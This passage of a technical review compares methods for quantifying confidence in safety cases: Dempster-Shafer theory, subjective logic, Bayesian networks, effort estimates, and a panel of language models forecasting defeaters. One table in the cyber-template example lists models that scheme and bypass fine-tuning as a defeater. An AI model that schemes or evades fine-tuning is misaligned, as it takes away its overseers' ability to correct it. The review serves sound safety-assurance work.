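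If an argument assigns 0.9 to the parent being true given the support, Dempster-Shafer theory leaves the remaining 0.1 uncommitted, whereas a Bayesian network would treat it as the probability that the parent is false. Dempster-Shafer theory can also represent a parent that is still true when a support is false, which the product rule cannot.

When a step has several supports, the assessor also judges their combined effect, which adds to the number of inputs. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* describes how experts assess each leaf by choosing one of five levels from fully rejectable to fully acceptable, and one of five levels of conviction. Converting these words to masses is a weak point. *A qualitative counterpart of belief functions with application to uncertainty propagation* warns that the numbers are often a naive encoding of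 qualitative judgements. Idmessaoud and colleagues therefore also developed a version without numbers.

### Subjective logic and the beta distribution

Subjective logic, developed by Audun Jøsang, uses the same three quantities and calls them an opinion. It adds a base rate, often set at 0.5, which is the probability the assessor would give the claim without any evidence. The expected probability of the claim is b + a × u, where b is belief, a is the base rate and u is uncertainty. For the invented assessment, this is 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.875.

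An opinion can also summarise a count of observations. With r favourable observations, s unfavourable ones and a constant W, which is usually 2,

- belief = r / (r + s + W)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + W)
- uncertainty = W / (r + s + W).

More observations reduce uncertainty, whether they support or contradict the claim. Each opinion corresponds to a beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each possible value of an unknown probability is. Its parameters are α = r + aW and β = s + (1 − a)W. With a base rate of 0.5 and no observations, the curve is flat. With 49 observations on each side, it has a narrow peak around 0.5, and most of its area lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The expected probability is 0.5 in both cases, but the narrower curve reflects more evidence.

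Duan and colleagues applied this idea to safety arguments in 2015. They combined independent sources using an operation now usually called cumulative fusion, which in effect adds up the sources' observations. When two sources both report the invented assessment, cumulative fusion and Dempster's rule give different results.

| Rule | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0.957 | 0.019 | 0.024 |
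| Cumulative fusion | 0.865 | 0.054 | 0.081 |

Dempster's rule treats the two sources as evidence about a single fact, so their agreement makes the fact more likely. Cumulative fusion treats them as two samples from a process that sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. A larger sample makes the estimate of the success rate more precise but does not raise it. Cumulative fusion is therefore better suited to a claim about how often a detector finds an object than to a claim that the developer has identified every hazard, which is either true or false.

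People can use the counts loosely, as in software built on the work of Duan and colleagues. In fortiss' *Quantitative Assessment of Assurance Cases*, the observations are defeaters that the developer has or has not ruled out. In one example, the developer has ruled out 15 of the 29 defeaters for the top claim. That count gives a trivial objection the same weight as one that would overturn the whole argument.

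### Opinions across a whole argument

Earlier work on subjective logic covered only some of the elements and links in a safety argument. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) assigns an opinion to every claim, assumption and item of evidence, and an operation to every link. It uses separate operations for necessary supports, alternatives and several sources on one claim. Each link also has two opinions of its own, one for when the support is true and one for when it is false.

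In one example, the top claim requires two subclaims. Each link gives the claim it supports 0.95 belief and 0.05 uncertainty if the support is true, and total disbelief if the support is false.

| Claim | What it rests on | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First subclaim | One line of evidence at 0.9, 0 and 0.1, and another line with no evidence | 0.82 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Second subclaim | Either of two measures, with evidence at 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
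| Top claim | Both subclaims | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

The empty line of evidence does not lower belief in the first subclaim, because adding a source that provides no information leaves the opinion from the other source unchanged. Doubt about the links matters more, because it limits belief in the top claim to 0.86 even when all the evidence is perfect.

A reader who multiplied the beliefs by hand would get 0.82 × 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 0.66 for the top claim instead of 0.74. The difference comes from the operation for necessary supports, which keeps the expected probabilities consistent by turning part of the uncertainty into belief. If both base rates are 0.5,

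combined belief = b₁b₂ + (b₁u₂ + u₁b₂) / 3.

For two necessary claims with the invented assessment, subjective logic gives a belief of 0.72, while Dempster-Shafer theory gives 0.64. The extra 0.08 comes from the assumed base rates rather than from evidence, so a reviewer who treats belief in subjective logic as a cautious minimum can be too confident.

Herd and colleagues also acknowledge that their operations for combining claims and sources assume independent evidence. In machine learning, several performance measures often come from the same dataset or model, so they may not be independent. Herd and colleagues leave that problem for future work.

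### Updating a cone detector's safety case

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) uses opinions to keep a safety case current while a system operates. Its example is a machine-learning component that helps a car recognise roadworks by detecting traffic cones. In tests before deployment, the component found 2,334 cones and missed 106. Counting these as favourable and unfavourable observations gives a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. Herd and Heinemann then added uncertainty by hand because they did not know how good the test dataset was.

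During operation, a monitor checks the camera images in groups of ten. An image counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Ten images without a violation give an opinion with a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17. If three of the ten images are violations, the belief falls to 0.58, the disbelief rises to 0.25, and the uncertainty stays the same.

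The update first uses cumulative fusion to add the new observations to the existing opinion about the detector. It then moves some of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief from the monitor. A violation therefore counts twice, once as an observation and once as a penalty. Herd and Heinemann chose this so that confidence would fall at once after a violation and recover slowly, as it did in their simulations. A short night-time drive left more uncertainty because it produced few observations.

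This is a sensible design for an alarm, but the resulting figure is no longer a probability that follows from the evidence. The method also assumes that the groups of images are independent, although consecutive groups may show the same cones in the same light. The simulator supplied the true position of every cone, information that a car on a real road would not have.

A more basic problem is that the starting opinion uses a probability inside the claim as if it were confidence in the claim. The 0.9558 is roughly the chance that the detector finds a given cone, whereas confidence that it performs well enough depends on the required detection rate. If the test cones were representative and independent, the same counts would make it almost certain that the detector finds at least 90% of cones, but leave less than a 0.1% chance that it finds at least 97%. An assessor should state the required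 rate in the claim and calculate confidence from the beta distribution.

### Soundness, counterevidence and strength

Bloomfield and Rushby object that methods based on Dempster-Shafer theory or subjective logic make three judgements at once: whether the argument is logically sound, whether it survives the evidence against it, and how strongly the remaining evidence supports it. In Assurance 2.0, assessors make these judgements separately, and the finished argument is entirely positive. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that Dempster-Shafer theory could plausibly help assess what a piece of evidence shows, but they think it represents the logical steps above the evidence poorly.

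The failed test supports their objection. When Graydon and Holloway added a code inspection with 0.6 belief and no disbelief to the proof and the failed test, belief in the software's correctness rose to 0.51 and disbelief fell to 0.47, even though the inspection had not explained why the test failed. A compiler setting that neither the proof nor the inspection covered might have caused the failure, and the engineers should find out before anyone calculates confidence.

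Supporters of Dempster-Shafer theory mainly want to represent ignorance. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* mentions the common argument that a single probability does not separate randomness in the world from lack of knowledge. *Uncertainty Elicitation and Propagation in GSN Models of Assurance Cases* favours the theory because it can represent incomplete information. Herd and Heinemann acknowledge that probability theory can do this too, if the assessor gives a distribution over possible probabilities instead of a single figure. They prefer subjective logic because it has ready-made operations for carrying the uncertainty through an argument.

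A safety argument can also represent ignorance without numbers. *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) marks each claim as true, false or uncertain. A claim counts as true or false only if the evidence points clearly one way, its interpretation is uncontroversial, its source is trustworthy and the methods behind it are sound. Otherwise, the assessor may still assume the claim if someone can enforce it or detect when it fails. If the justification for a step is uncertain or false, the parent claim is uncertain regardless of its subclaims.

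Hafver and colleagues tried this on a tool that uses machine learning to find cracks in photographs. The tool matched human experts who looked at the same photographs, but nobody had settled whether experts would find more cracks by inspecting a structure in person. The claim that the tool was as good as physical inspection therefore remained uncertain. The researchers considered replacing the three values with probabilities but advised against it, because the numbers would look more precise than the underlying knowledge justified.

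How useful Dempster-Shafer theory is in a finished safety case depends largely on whether any counterevidence remains. If developers have resolved all of it, as Assurance 2.0 requires, disbelief is zero in every leaf. Belief then follows the product rule for independent necessary claims and the product of doubts for independent sources, and uncertainty is the same as doubt. The theory is more useful when some counterevidence cannot be resolved before the decision, such as the commercial pressure on executives not to withdraw a model. Developers can then use it to show how much of the doubt comes from reasons to think a claim is false and how much from a lack of evidence.

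## How much information, effort and computation does each method need?

An assessor who records disbelief separately from uncertainty can say more about each piece of evidence but must supply more figures. Practitioners name the extra work as a main barrier to using confidence methods. In June 2026, Simon Diemert and Jens Weber of the University of Victoria published *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, which gives what they believe is the first estimate of how that work grows with the size of a safety case.

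### Inputs for each leaf and step

The estimate covers Hobbs and Lloyd's Bayesian network with the noisy-AND and noisy-OR shortcuts, the Dempster-Shafer method of Idmessaoud and colleagues, and Diemert and Weber's own method, Certus, which they introduced in *Certus* (2025). In Certus, assessors describe their belief in words such as "high" or "very high", and each word stands for a range of values with blurred edges. For each argument step, they either pick a ready-made rule, such as taking the lowest belief among the supports, or write their own.

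The table compares the inputs that these methods and the arithmetic rules require. The counts for the noisy network, the Dempster-Shafer method and Certus come from Diemert and Weber, and the others follow from the rules.

| Method | Inputs per leaf | Inputs per step with n supports | With three supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| One arithmetic rule for the whole argument | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| An arithmetic rule chosen for each step | 1 | 1 | 1 |
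| Weighted average, with one weight per support | 1 | n + 1 | 4 |
| Bayesian network with noisy-AND or noisy-OR | 1 | n + 2 | 5 |
| Bayesian network with a full table | 1 | 2ⁿ | 8 |
| Dempster-Shafer method | 2 | 2n + 3 | 9 |
| Certus, with every combination written out | 1 | 9ⁿ | 729 |

The noisy network's inputs are a weight for each support, the leakage, and the choice between "and" and "or". With two supports, that makes four inputs. A full table also needs four, and it can represent relationships that the shortcuts cannot, so the shortcuts save work only on steps with three or more supports. The last row is an extreme case because Certus has nine levels of belief, and an assessor who wrote a separate outcome for every combination of three supports would write 729.

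### Estimated hours for a whole safety case

Diemert and Weber model a safety case as a regular tree of claims with evidence at the bottom. To make the tree a realistic size, they averaged the sizes of six published cases, which had between 261 and 503 nodes. Three of the cases concern the protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider, pipeline inspection and a medical ventilator. A tree with ten levels and an average of 1.72 supports per claim is close to the average size, with 226 argument steps and 132 leaves, or roughly 350 nodes.

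In the worst case, the assessor sets every input by hand. In the average case, the assessor does this for one step in five. For the rest, the assessor chooses the type of step and software fills in default values. Diemert's earlier analyses give some support for the one-in-five figure, because 21% of their steps needed a custom rule. Diemert and Weber assumed five minutes for each decision about a leaf and 30 seconds for each decision about a step, and say they chose both times by intuition. The hours in the next table are calculated from these assumed times, not measured.

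| Method | Worst-case decisions | Average-case decisions | Average-case hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 971 | 480 | 14 |
| Dempster-Shafer | 1,716 | 735 | 26 |
| Certus | 10,141 | 390 | 13 |

In the model, Dempster-Shafer theory takes almost twice as many hours as a Bayesian network. Nearly all of the difference comes from the assumption that each leaf needs two ratings, for acceptability and for conviction, and that each rating takes five minutes. Most of that time presumably goes on reading the evidence, which the assessor has to do only once. If the two ratings together took five minutes, the total would fall from 26 hours to about 15.

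The results for Certus are also less settled than the table suggests. The paper reports a worst case of 270 hours, but its own formula gives about 93. An earlier version of the analysis, in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026), used the same assumed times but put the average case at 24 hours. That would make Certus slower than the Bayesian network instead of slightly faster, but the printed formula supports the later figure of 13 hours.

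Diemert also reports applying Certus to part of the ventilator case, which required 144 decisions and took him about four hours over two sessions. That is about 1.7 minutes per decision, compared with 2.0 in the model. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because Diemert invented the method and did the assessment alone. He also made up the evidence ratings for the demonstration, so the four hours did not include reviewing real test reports, which is the longest step in the model.

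### The same estimate for simple arithmetic

Diemert and Weber did not include the arithmetic rules, so the arithmetic rows below are a new calculation using their tree and their assumed times. An assessor needs 11 hours to judge 132 leaves at five minutes each. That is the total if the same rule applies throughout the argument. Choosing a rule for each of the 226 steps, at 30 seconds a step, adds 1.9 hours.

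| Method | Hours on leaves | Hours on steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One arithmetic rule throughout | 11.0 | 0 | 11.0 |
| An arithmetic rule chosen for each step | 11.0 | 1.9 | 12.9 |
| Bayesian network, mostly default settings | 11.0 | 2.9 | 13.9 |
| A weighted average at every step | 11.0 | 5.1 | 16.1 |
| Bayesian network, every input set by hand | 11.0 | 7.0 | 18.0 |

Judging the leaves takes most of the time in every row. Choosing an arithmetic rule for each step takes only about an hour less than using a network with mostly default settings, so saving effort is a poor reason to prefer arithmetic to that kind of network.

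The default weights can give a claim too much confidence. Diemert and Weber assume that the software divides the weight equally among the supports. If a claim needs two supports, each gets a weight of one half, and a noisy-AND gives the claim 25% confidence even when both supports are certainly false. In Diemert's tests of this setting, a claim whose five supports each had 10% confidence came out at 37%. An assessor who noticed this would have to reset the weights by hand, which would bring the total closer to 18 hours.

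The model also leaves out the work of determining how supports depend on one another. Selecting "independent" from a menu takes no more than thirty seconds, but checking whether testing and static analysis really have different weaknesses could take days. The network in the model copies the argument's tree, and adding variables for shared causes requires more inputs. Bloomfield and Rushby needed 13 inputs for their software-testing network, which covers a single argument step, while the model allows fewer than four for an average step.

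Sideclaims could add even more. If each of the 226 steps had a sideclaim that took five minutes to judge, the assessor would need another 19 hours. The added time would be the same under any of the methods, because it depends on how fully the author has written out the argument.

### How an assessor arrives at a number for a leaf

Some leaves may need far less than five minutes and others far more. Diemert and Weber give the example of checking whether someone approved a document, which takes seconds. Barrett and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI. One claim in the cyber template is that the model did not score above a set baseline in an evaluation, and a reviewed record of the result is enough to set confidence at 1. The claim that a developer would take its model offline within a day is much harder to assess, because the assessor has to forecast how executives would behave when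 a shutdown was costing them money.

Bloomfield and Rushby divide the judgement into two claims. The first is about what the evidence is, for example that tests reached a specified level of coverage, and is usually close to certain. The second is about what the evidence means, for example that the program contains no unreachable code. The number for the leaf is the probability of the second claim given the first, multiplied by confidence in any sideclaim.

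Before accepting that number, they check the weight of the evidence. Besides Keynes's measure, they use one named after the statistician I. J. Good, which shows how well the evidence separates a true claim from a false one:

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)],

where E is the evidence and C is the claim. The fraction inside the logarithm is the likelihood ratio. For a passed test in their software-testing network, the ratio was about 3. Requiring a highly testable specification first raised it to about 7.5, which in base-ten logarithms took Good's measure from 0.47 to 0.87.

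The likelihood ratio also shows how much a leaf's number can depend on what the assessor believed beforehand. By Bayes' theorem,

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The network started with 98.51% confidence that the system was correct, which is odds of about 66 to 1. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 3 gives odds of nearly 200 to 1, or about 99.5%. An assessor who started at 50% and saw the same test result would reach only 75%. Both figures could be defensible, but the later calculation would not show that they differ because of the starting confidence in the system and not because of the test. Reporting the likelihood ratio next to the confidence would show this.

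Barrett and colleagues note that Bloomfield and Rushby set no threshold for how strong the evidence must be, presumably because it depends on the stakes. They also note that all the proposed measures can be calculated from only the claim's probability before the evidence and its probability after. Checking the strength of the evidence therefore adds one judgement per leaf, whichever method then propagates confidence up the tree.

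A second piece of evidence requires further judgements. If E₁ is the first piece and E₂ the second, the assessor multiplies the existing confidence by

P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁).

The increase is largest when the second piece of evidence would be unlikely overall but likely if the claim is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that evidence about dark-web monitoring gives 60% confidence that the developer would detect attacks in time. The assessor thinks a good result from the security teams' shared feeds has a 90% chance if the claim is true and a 75% chance overall. That result would raise confidence to 0.6 × 0.90 / 0.75 = 72%. If the feeds only repeated what the chat groups had already shown, a good result would be equally likely whether or not the claim is true, and confidence would stay at 60%. This method is more careful than assuming the two sources are independent, but the assessor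 has to estimate two conditional probabilities.

### A panel of language models

Experts can give very different figures for the same leaf. The Delphi method is a standard way to pool their judgements. Experts make separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. This takes a lot of expert time, and another panel might reach a different answer.

Barrett and colleagues tried replacing the experts with 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They assigned the instances 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or regulatory policy analyst, and used a setting that made the answers more varied. Each instance estimated the probability of an event, then saw the results of the round and estimated again. This stopped after five rounds, or sooner if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below ten percentage points. The final figure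 was a weighted average that gave more weight to instances whose answers had changed little between rounds.

Barrett and colleagues tested the procedure on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All the questions went online after 1 December 2023, and the model's training data ended in October 2023, so the model could not have read the answers. The simulated panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. Barrett and colleagues add that the humans had an advantage, because their forecasts could draw on more than six months of later news. The panel was wrong more often on questions where its members disagreed, although this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

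They then asked the panel how likely it was that eight defeaters in the cyber template would hold. The estimates included the following.

| Defeater | Estimate | Standard deviation over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Threat actors' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% | 4 points |
| Cyber risks outpace monitoring | 71% | 6 points |
| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69% | 5 points |
| Developers have incentives not to shut the model down | 67% | 6 points |
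| Developers have limited visibility of enhancements to the model | 62% | 7 points |
| Models scheme and bypass fine-tuning | 19% | 5 points |

Barrett and colleagues see the small spread between runs as a sign of an objective and reproducible process. Reproducibility is useful because a reviewer could rerun the panel and get roughly the same answer. But 50 instances of one model share the same training data and probably make many of the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people with separate experience. Giving more weight to instances that rarely change their answers favors those that stick to wrong answers as much as those that stick to right ones.

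The calibration result is also easy to overrate, because a forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell one question from another. If 40% of all such questions resolve "yes", a forecaster who answered 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated. The panel may have this problem to some degree, because seven of its eight figures for the defeaters lie between 62% and 73%, although the defeaters concern quite different things. A newer model might tell questions apart better, and Barrett and colleagues expect adding human experts to help.

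Even a good panel would struggle to give estimates as precise as safety arguments require. In the shutdown argument, each of the seven leaves needed about 99.3% confidence for the parent claim to reach 95%. If experts are considered to agree when their estimates have a standard deviation of nearly ten points, their consensus cannot distinguish 99.3% from 95%. Using 95% for each leaf would reduce the product from 0.95 to 0.70. Such a panel is better suited to ranking doubts than to supplying numbers for the final calculation.

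It would at least need little computation. With 50 instances of the model and at most five rounds, a case with 132 leaves would take no more than 33,000 short queries. People would still have to write the question for each leaf and decide which evidence to include in it.

### Computing time

Once the assessor has supplied the inputs, the arithmetic rules require one pass from the leaves to the top claim, with about one multiplication or addition per support. A spreadsheet can do this instantly for a case with 350 nodes.

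Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact calculation in general Bayesian networks is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast on every large network. *Probabilistic Inferences in Bayesian Networks* (2010) cites this proof and describes the main exception. In the early 1980s, Judea Pearl published an exact method that is fast for polytrees, which are networks where at most one path connects any two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A network that copies an argument tree is a polytree, so the worst-case result does not apply to it. Learning the best polytree from data is NP-hard, according to *On the Parameterized Complexity of Polytree Learning* (2021), but safety engineers draw their networks by hand.

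A shared cause breaks this structure. For example, if one response team affects both detection and removal, two paths connect the team to the parent claim. Pearl's remedy was to fix the value of the shared variable, solve the simpler network that remains, and repeat for each other value. The invented example with one team behind two claims used this method. Each additional true-or-false cause at most doubles the number of passes through the tree, so ten causes require up to 1,024 passes. For a tree of 350 nodes, that means a few hundred thousand small calculations, which take an ordinary computer about a second or less. Forty causes would require up to about a trillion passes.

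Other exact methods can often do much better than that, because a shared cause usually affects only part of the argument. Their running time depends mainly on the size of the largest group of variables that the software has to consider together, and grows exponentially with it. The tutorial *Exact and approximate inference in graphical models* (2015) concludes that exact calculation "should not be systematically ruled out", because many problems that look complicated have only small groups.

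Dempster-Shafer theory can also be slow, because up to 2ᴺ sets can carry mass when there are N possibilities, as *Approximations for Decision Making in the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (2013) explains. With ten possibilities there are 1,023 non-empty sets, and combining two sources by Dempster's rule could involve about a million pairs of sets. In general, combining sources this way is #P-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in the class of counting problems called #P. *A Belief Model for Conflicting and Uncertain Evidence* (2023) extends this result to a broader family of belief calculations that includes Dempster's rule.

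The difficulty disappears for a single safety claim because only three sets can carry mass. Combining two sources takes nine multiplications, so combining ten sources one after another takes 81. *Dempster's Rule for Evidence Ordered in a Complete Directed Acyclic Graph* describes Jeffrey Barnett's earlier result that the time grows only in proportion to the number of possibilities if each source supports a single possibility or rules one out. Evidence for or against a true-or-false claim always has that form.

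The exponential growth could return if an assessor treated the entire argument as one problem. A case with 132 true-or-false leaves has about 5 × 10³⁹ combinations of values, and Dempster-Shafer theory allows mass on any set of those combinations. The methods for safety cases avoid this by calculating one step of the argument at a time. This works if each piece of evidence supports only one branch, but if the same test report supports two branches, the calculation may count it as two independent reports.

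Researchers have found ways to reduce the computation when evidence does bear on several claims at once. *Propagation of Belief Functions* (2013) groups possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish, so the software has fewer sets to handle. *A Monte-Carlo Algorithm for Dempster-Shafer Belief* (Wilson, 2013) instead estimates belief by random sampling. The software draws one set from each source with probability equal to the set's mass, discards the draw if the sets contradict one another, and counts how often the remaining draws support the claim. The time grows only in proportion to the number of possibilities and sources, provided that the sources do not conflict too much. About one draw in ten would be usable for the failed test and formal proof with a conflict of 0.90, compared with one in 10,000 for Zadeh's example of the two doctors.

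Computing time hardly matters for cases the size of the six published ones. Even repeating a calculation 10,000 times to see how the result responds to different inputs would be quick for a tree. Computing time could become a constraint if software added a variable for every reviewer, tool and dataset behind the evidence, since these variables would link many branches. But someone would also have to estimate how reliable each reviewer and tool is, and how much each report depends on them. With hundreds of such links, the lack of defensible estimates would probably become a constraint before computing time did.

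## Can reviewers and decision-makers follow and check the result?

The people who act on a confidence figure are usually not the ones who produced it. A method can be transparent to them in some of these senses but not others: they can repeat the calculation, see its assumptions, or understand what the result means for their decision. A reviewer can multiply seven numbers without noticing that the multiplication assumes independence, and an executive can misread a figure that two engineers have checked. Diemert likewise treats understandable mechanics and interpretable results as separate requirements for a confidence method.

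### Repeating the calculation and seeing its assumptions

| Method | Repeating the calculation | Seeing the assumptions | Understanding the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic | Easy by hand | Hard, unless the author explains the choice of rule | One figure, easy to misread |
| Bayesian network | Needs software, except for small steps | Arrows show dependencies, but tables hold their strength | One figure, easy to misread |
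| Dempster-Shafer theory | Needs the combination rule and any scales behind the labels | Ignorance is visible, but the treatment of conflict is not | Needs an explanation of belief, disbelief and uncertainty |

Barrett and colleagues consider the product rule and the sum of doubts simple enough for non-technical decision-makers to check by hand, and expect this to increase trust. A reader checking by hand can find the error in Bloomfield and Rushby's weighted average in a minute, but has to rebuild their software-testing network to discover that its published results do not follow from the printed inputs.

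A correct multiplication can still rest on a bad assumption. A reviewer can't tell from 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8 = 0.174 whether the assessor considered the budget and staff that the three activities share. The choice of rule matters even more, since it moved the result for one set of three subclaims from 0.55 to 0.997. In Bloomfield and Rushby's approach, the sideclaim of a step can state that two lines of support are diverse enough, so a reviewer should expect to find the reason for the choice there.

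In a Bayesian network, a missing arrow between two monitoring feeds is an assumption that a reviewer can see and challenge. The strength of each dependency is harder to inspect. Diemert gives a small example in which the claim is that the temperature will fall below zero overnight. The assessor has 0.7 confidence in historical records and 0.9 in a predictive model, and combines them by noisy-AND with weights of 0.3 and 0.8 and a leakage of 0.2:

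(1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.3 × 0.3) × (1 − 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.67.

The leakage limits confidence to 0.80 however good the evidence is, but a reviewer can't see this limit from the two arrows in the diagram. Diemert admits that choosing the weights may take "mental gymnastics", and relays a question that Chris Hobbs uses: if everything else were perfect but this claim were false, how much would we reduce our belief in the parent claim? A reviewer could ask the assessor the same question and compare the answer with the table.

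Users of Dempster-Shafer methods often enter and read their ratings of acceptability and conviction on a grid, which rules out combinations such as full acceptance with no conviction. A reader can find a result on the grid without knowing the mathematics, but auditing that result takes more knowledge. When Cyra and Górski surveyed people to calibrate their scale, the gap between "high" and "very high" confidence differed from the gap between "very high" and "for sure", so a reviewer who assumed equal spacing would get a different answer. The reviewer would also have to know the rival combination rules. For the contradictory formal proof and failed test, Dempster's rule leaves an uncertainty of 0.03 and Yager's leaves 0.905. An outsider who knew only one rule would have no reason to question its result.

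### What practitioners think of the numbers

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases, which include safety cases. They emailed 29 people from their professional networks. Of the 25 who replied, 19 met the entry criteria and were interviewed. One interviewer asked everyone the same questions, and two analysts labelled the transcripts independently before comparing their labels. The participants had worked in assurance for 16 years on average, most often in the car industry, aviation and defence. None listed frontier AI among their industries.

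All 19 participants used review by peers or independent experts to gain confidence in a case. Twelve had used defeaters, nine had used checklists, and five had examined arguments step by step. Only two had used a quantitative method on a real system. The next table compares participants' opinions of quantitative methods with their experience.

| Experience of quantitative methods | Negative | Positive | No opinion | Unclear |
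|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had used one on a real system | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Knew of them but had not used one | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Did not know of them | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Unclear | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **13** | **1** | **2** | **3** |

Thirteen participants were negative about quantitative methods, one was positive, and five were neutral or unclear. None of the 13 critics had clearly used a quantitative method on a real project, although some participants had tried small examples. The critics' answers explain why experienced people decline to start using these methods, but they are not reports of the methods failing.

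Some critics doubted that the methods work at all. One participant said that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because people trust calculations elsewhere in engineering and might trust this one too. Another thought that a single figure combined too much uncertain information to be worth the effort. A third imagined telling a regulator that the team was 86% confident its system would not harm anyone, and then having to prove the 86%. A fourth said people may understand their processes very well and still be unable to quantify that understanding.

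The last two objections concern the inputs, so they apply to simple arithmetic as much as to Bayesian networks. A regulator who can repeat the multiplication will still ask where the 0.8 came from. Ten participants named difficulty interpreting results as a barrier, and nine named subjectivity. One asked whom to believe if two assessors entered totally different numbers.

The one favourable opinion came from a participant who had used a Bayesian method, starting with an arbitrary prior probability and asking experts to assess the result. The experts found this easier than producing a figure from nothing, but their answers may have stayed too close to the starting value. The same participant also described a search for defeaters in the safety cases that the company had been producing for each product release. The search did not depend on any calculation, and it found about 25 problems that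 the team had missed, around 12 of which were hard to fix.

The sample is too small and informal to show what proportion of the profession holds each view. However, Diemert reports that 90% of the themes had appeared by the eleventh interview and all by the eighteenth, so the list of concerns is probably fairly complete for people like the participants. Despite these concerns, 17 participants said that assessing confidence had helped their projects, and 14 had used the results to communicate with others, compared with six who had used them to support a decision to deploy.

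### Finding the weak points in a case

A reviewer often cares more about which part of the case to question than about the final figure. Sensitivity analysis helps find that part by changing one input at a time and recording how the result changes. Guiochet and colleagues proposed showing the outcome as a tornado diagram, with one bar for each input and the widest at the top. These are the values for Diemert's weather example.

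| Input | Present value | Result at the worst value | Result at the best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | 0.2 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Predictive model | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Historical records | 0.7 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

The assessor is more confident in the model than in the records, but losing the model would lower overall confidence far more than losing the records. Removing the 0.2 leakage would raise confidence more than perfecting either source, so the reviewer should first ask what doubt it represents.

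A reviewer learns much less from this exercise under the product rule, because the list of inputs is enough to rank the leaves in the same order. Making a leaf certain divides the result by that leaf's confidence, so the least certain leaf always gives the largest gain. In the shutdown argument, certainty about the detection evidence would raise the result from 0.174 to 0.29, while certainty about the revision evidence would raise it only to 0.19.

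Software can also mark weak points by colour, which helps reviewers scan a large case. Clarissa, a tool for Assurance 2.0, colours each claim according to its confidence, which it can calculate by the sum of doubts. Under that rule, confidence can only fall towards the top of the case, so a bad colour near the top may mean only that the argument has many leaves. The three shutdown subclaims, at 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5, would give their parent a confidence of zero. Bloomfield and Rushby now suggest using the product and the sum of doubts as supplementary warnings, because a weak subclaim strongly affects both. For invented subclaims at 0.95, 0.95 and 0.5, the average is 0.80 and the product is 0.45, a gap wide enough to justify looking at the individual figures.

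A Bayesian network lets a reviewer check whether the evidence would look any different if the system were unsafe, which the arithmetic rules cannot do. Bloomfield and Rushby used this check to find that the test oracle was the weak point in their software-testing example. Their original argument had assumed that the oracle was correct, so they revised it to support that assumption with claims about the specification's testability and about reviews of the oracle. A reader can follow this improvement without looking at the network.

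These experiments can only vary what the model contains. In the invented example of two monitoring feeds, treating the feeds as independent gives 0.99 confidence that at least one works, and losing either feed lowers this to 0.90. If the network includes the response team behind both feeds, setting the team to "inadequate" lowers confidence to 0.82. A reviewer whose network omits the team would conclude that the monitoring was robust.

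Dempster-Shafer theory can show what kind of work a case needs. In the invented example with seven necessary leaves, the parent claim had a belief of 0.21 and a plausibility of 0.70. Even if further evidence settled every open question in the developer's favour, belief would rise only to 0.70. A developer who needs a belief of 0.95 must therefore address the evidence against the claims as well as run more tests.

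Barrett and colleagues use what-if changes to decide which defeater to investigate first. Defeaters that threaten the argument's logic, or could force a major redesign, come before all others. For the rest, the team adds the probability that the defeater is real to the rise in confidence if someone refutes it, and divides the total by the effort required. The team can also weight each term. With equal weights and invented values, the two defeaters in the shutdown argument score as follows:

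- attacks go unnoticed: (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38
- executives decline to shut the model down: (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85.

The calculated rise in confidence hardly affects these scores. Without it, the scores are 1.25 and 0.81 and the ranking is the same, so a team could have reached it without propagating confidence. Barrett and colleagues recognise that the probability term dominates the scores and recommend testing different weights.

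### Presenting confidence to executives

The executive who approves a deployment may have little technical background. Barrett and colleagues propose a diagram for such readers that rates at least the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement, and the numerical confidence. The numerical confidence is low in their sample diagram, which they think would rightly lead the executive to ask questions.

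The first three ratings in this diagram would not help the executive tell apart cases that have passed all of Assurance 2.0's checks. Bloomfield and Rushby say every such case will have robust evidence, a sound argument and scientific agreement, so all three ratings would be high. The executive could then compare these cases only by the number, which Bloomfield and Rushby warn against taking at face value. The diagram would be more useful if it also named the rule used to calculate the number and the leaf that contributes most doubt.

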